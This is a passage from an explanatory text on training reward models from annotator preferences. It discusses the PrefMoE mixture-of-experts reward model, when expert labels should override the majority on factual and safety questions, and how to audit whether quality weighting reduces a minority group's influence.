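A developer can stop looking for one set of scores and train a model that represents several. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, do this for simulated robots. Their reward model contains four parts, which they call experts, and each one scores a robot's movements in its own way. A small network looks at the movements and decides how much each expert should count. The final reward is the weighted average:

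$$r(\sigma)=\sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(\sigma)\,r_k(\sigma), \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(\sigma)=1,$$

where $\sigma$ is the sequence of movements, $r_k$ is the score from expert $k$ and $g_k$ is its weight. PrefMoE had the highest average result in each of three areas, although no method won on every task.

This design wouldn't help the twenty cautious annotators. The weights $g_k$ depend on what the robot did, not on who is judging, so each sequence still gets one score. For a contested pair of chatbot answers, the model would learn the same 80–20 compromise as an ordinary reward model. An extra term in the loss also pushes the four experts towards equal use on average, regardless of how many people hold each view.

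To represent both groups, the model needs information about the annotator during training and about the user afterwards. Li and colleagues found that adapting safety models to individuals improved predictions of their harm ratings, though the models still left much unexplained. The developer also needs enough labels from each person or group, and permission to use information about users. A general-purpose chatbot must also have a default for users it has no information about, so the developer still has to decide how much influence each group should have on that default.

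### Where one standard is right

Protecting every group's share of influence would preserve mistakes on some questions. Suppose the eighty annotators believe a common myth about a drug, and the other twenty are pharmacists who know the safe dose. The eighty shouldn't get 80% of the influence over that answer just because they are the majority. Consensus weights would be even worse, because they would cut the pharmacists' share to 9% if the myth affected 30% of the pairs.

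Gold questions from experts would correct the ranking. The pharmacists would get a weight of 1 and the others 0.4, giving the pharmacists 38% of the total weight. They would still lose on the pairs affected by the myth, because the others' combined weight is 32 and theirs is 20. For facts that matter, the developer should therefore use the expert answer as the label rather than rely on weights to produce it.

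The same applies to some safety rules. If specialists agree that an answer would help someone build a weapon, the model should not reflect the view of an annotator who finds it harmless, even one time in five. A single missed case can do great harm, and a developer needs a rule it can explain and enforce. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept a single standard when annotators understand the question in the same way, have stable views and can express them through the task. They think many comparisons with a clear difference in quality meet these conditions.

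The argument depends on experts agreeing, and the psychiatrists who judged mental health answers did not. Some questions about safety-critical topics also aren't purely factual. Experts can say which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, but whether a chatbot should discuss those mixtures with an anonymous adult is partly a question about acceptable risk. The developer should decide which questions have a single standard before seeing who disagrees, because afterwards it is tempting to conclude that the dissenters were wrong.

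### Auditing influence

An audit starts with each group's share of the total weight:

$$\text{share before}=\frac{\sum_{a\in g} n_a}{\sum_a n_a}, \qquad \text{share after}=\frac{\sum_{a\in g} n_a w_a}{\sum_a n_a w_a}.$$

In the example, with 30% of pairs contested, the twenty annotators' share of the total weight falls from 20% to 9%. The developer should repeat the calculation for each topic, since a group can keep its overall share while losing influence on the topic where its views differ.

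Annotators should be grouped by opinion as well as by background. In PluriHarms, demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, yet the inconsistent annotators were much more lenient. A comparison by age, sex or politics could therefore look balanced even if the weights made the whole dataset stricter. Grouping annotators by their average harm rating, or by how they vote on contested pairs, would show this shift.

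A fall in a group's share justifies a closer look but doesn't prove unfairness. The next step is to list every pair whose majority label changed and every pair the method dropped. Dropped pairs are easy to forget because they have no new label. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which covers reward models for text, images and other media, removed 15% of its samples because annotators couldn't agree on the better output. In a dataset about values, a rule like that would delete the evidence of the minority's view.

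People, including members of any group that lost influence, should then read the pairs on the list, or a random sample of about 200 if it is long. They should see the prompt and both answers but not know which label came from the weights. For each pair, they record whether the old label was a factual error, a careless choice, a misreading of the instructions or a defensible preference. Counting the changed labels again with shuffled weights shows how many would change by chance.

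If nearly all the changes correct errors, the group's lower share reflects its accuracy, and the developer can keep the weights. If many replace one defensible preference with another, the developer should restore equal weights or fixed group shares on those topics and keep the quality weights elsewhere. If annotators misread the instructions, the developer should clarify them and collect new labels from the same people, because lowering their weight would not correct the misunderstanding.
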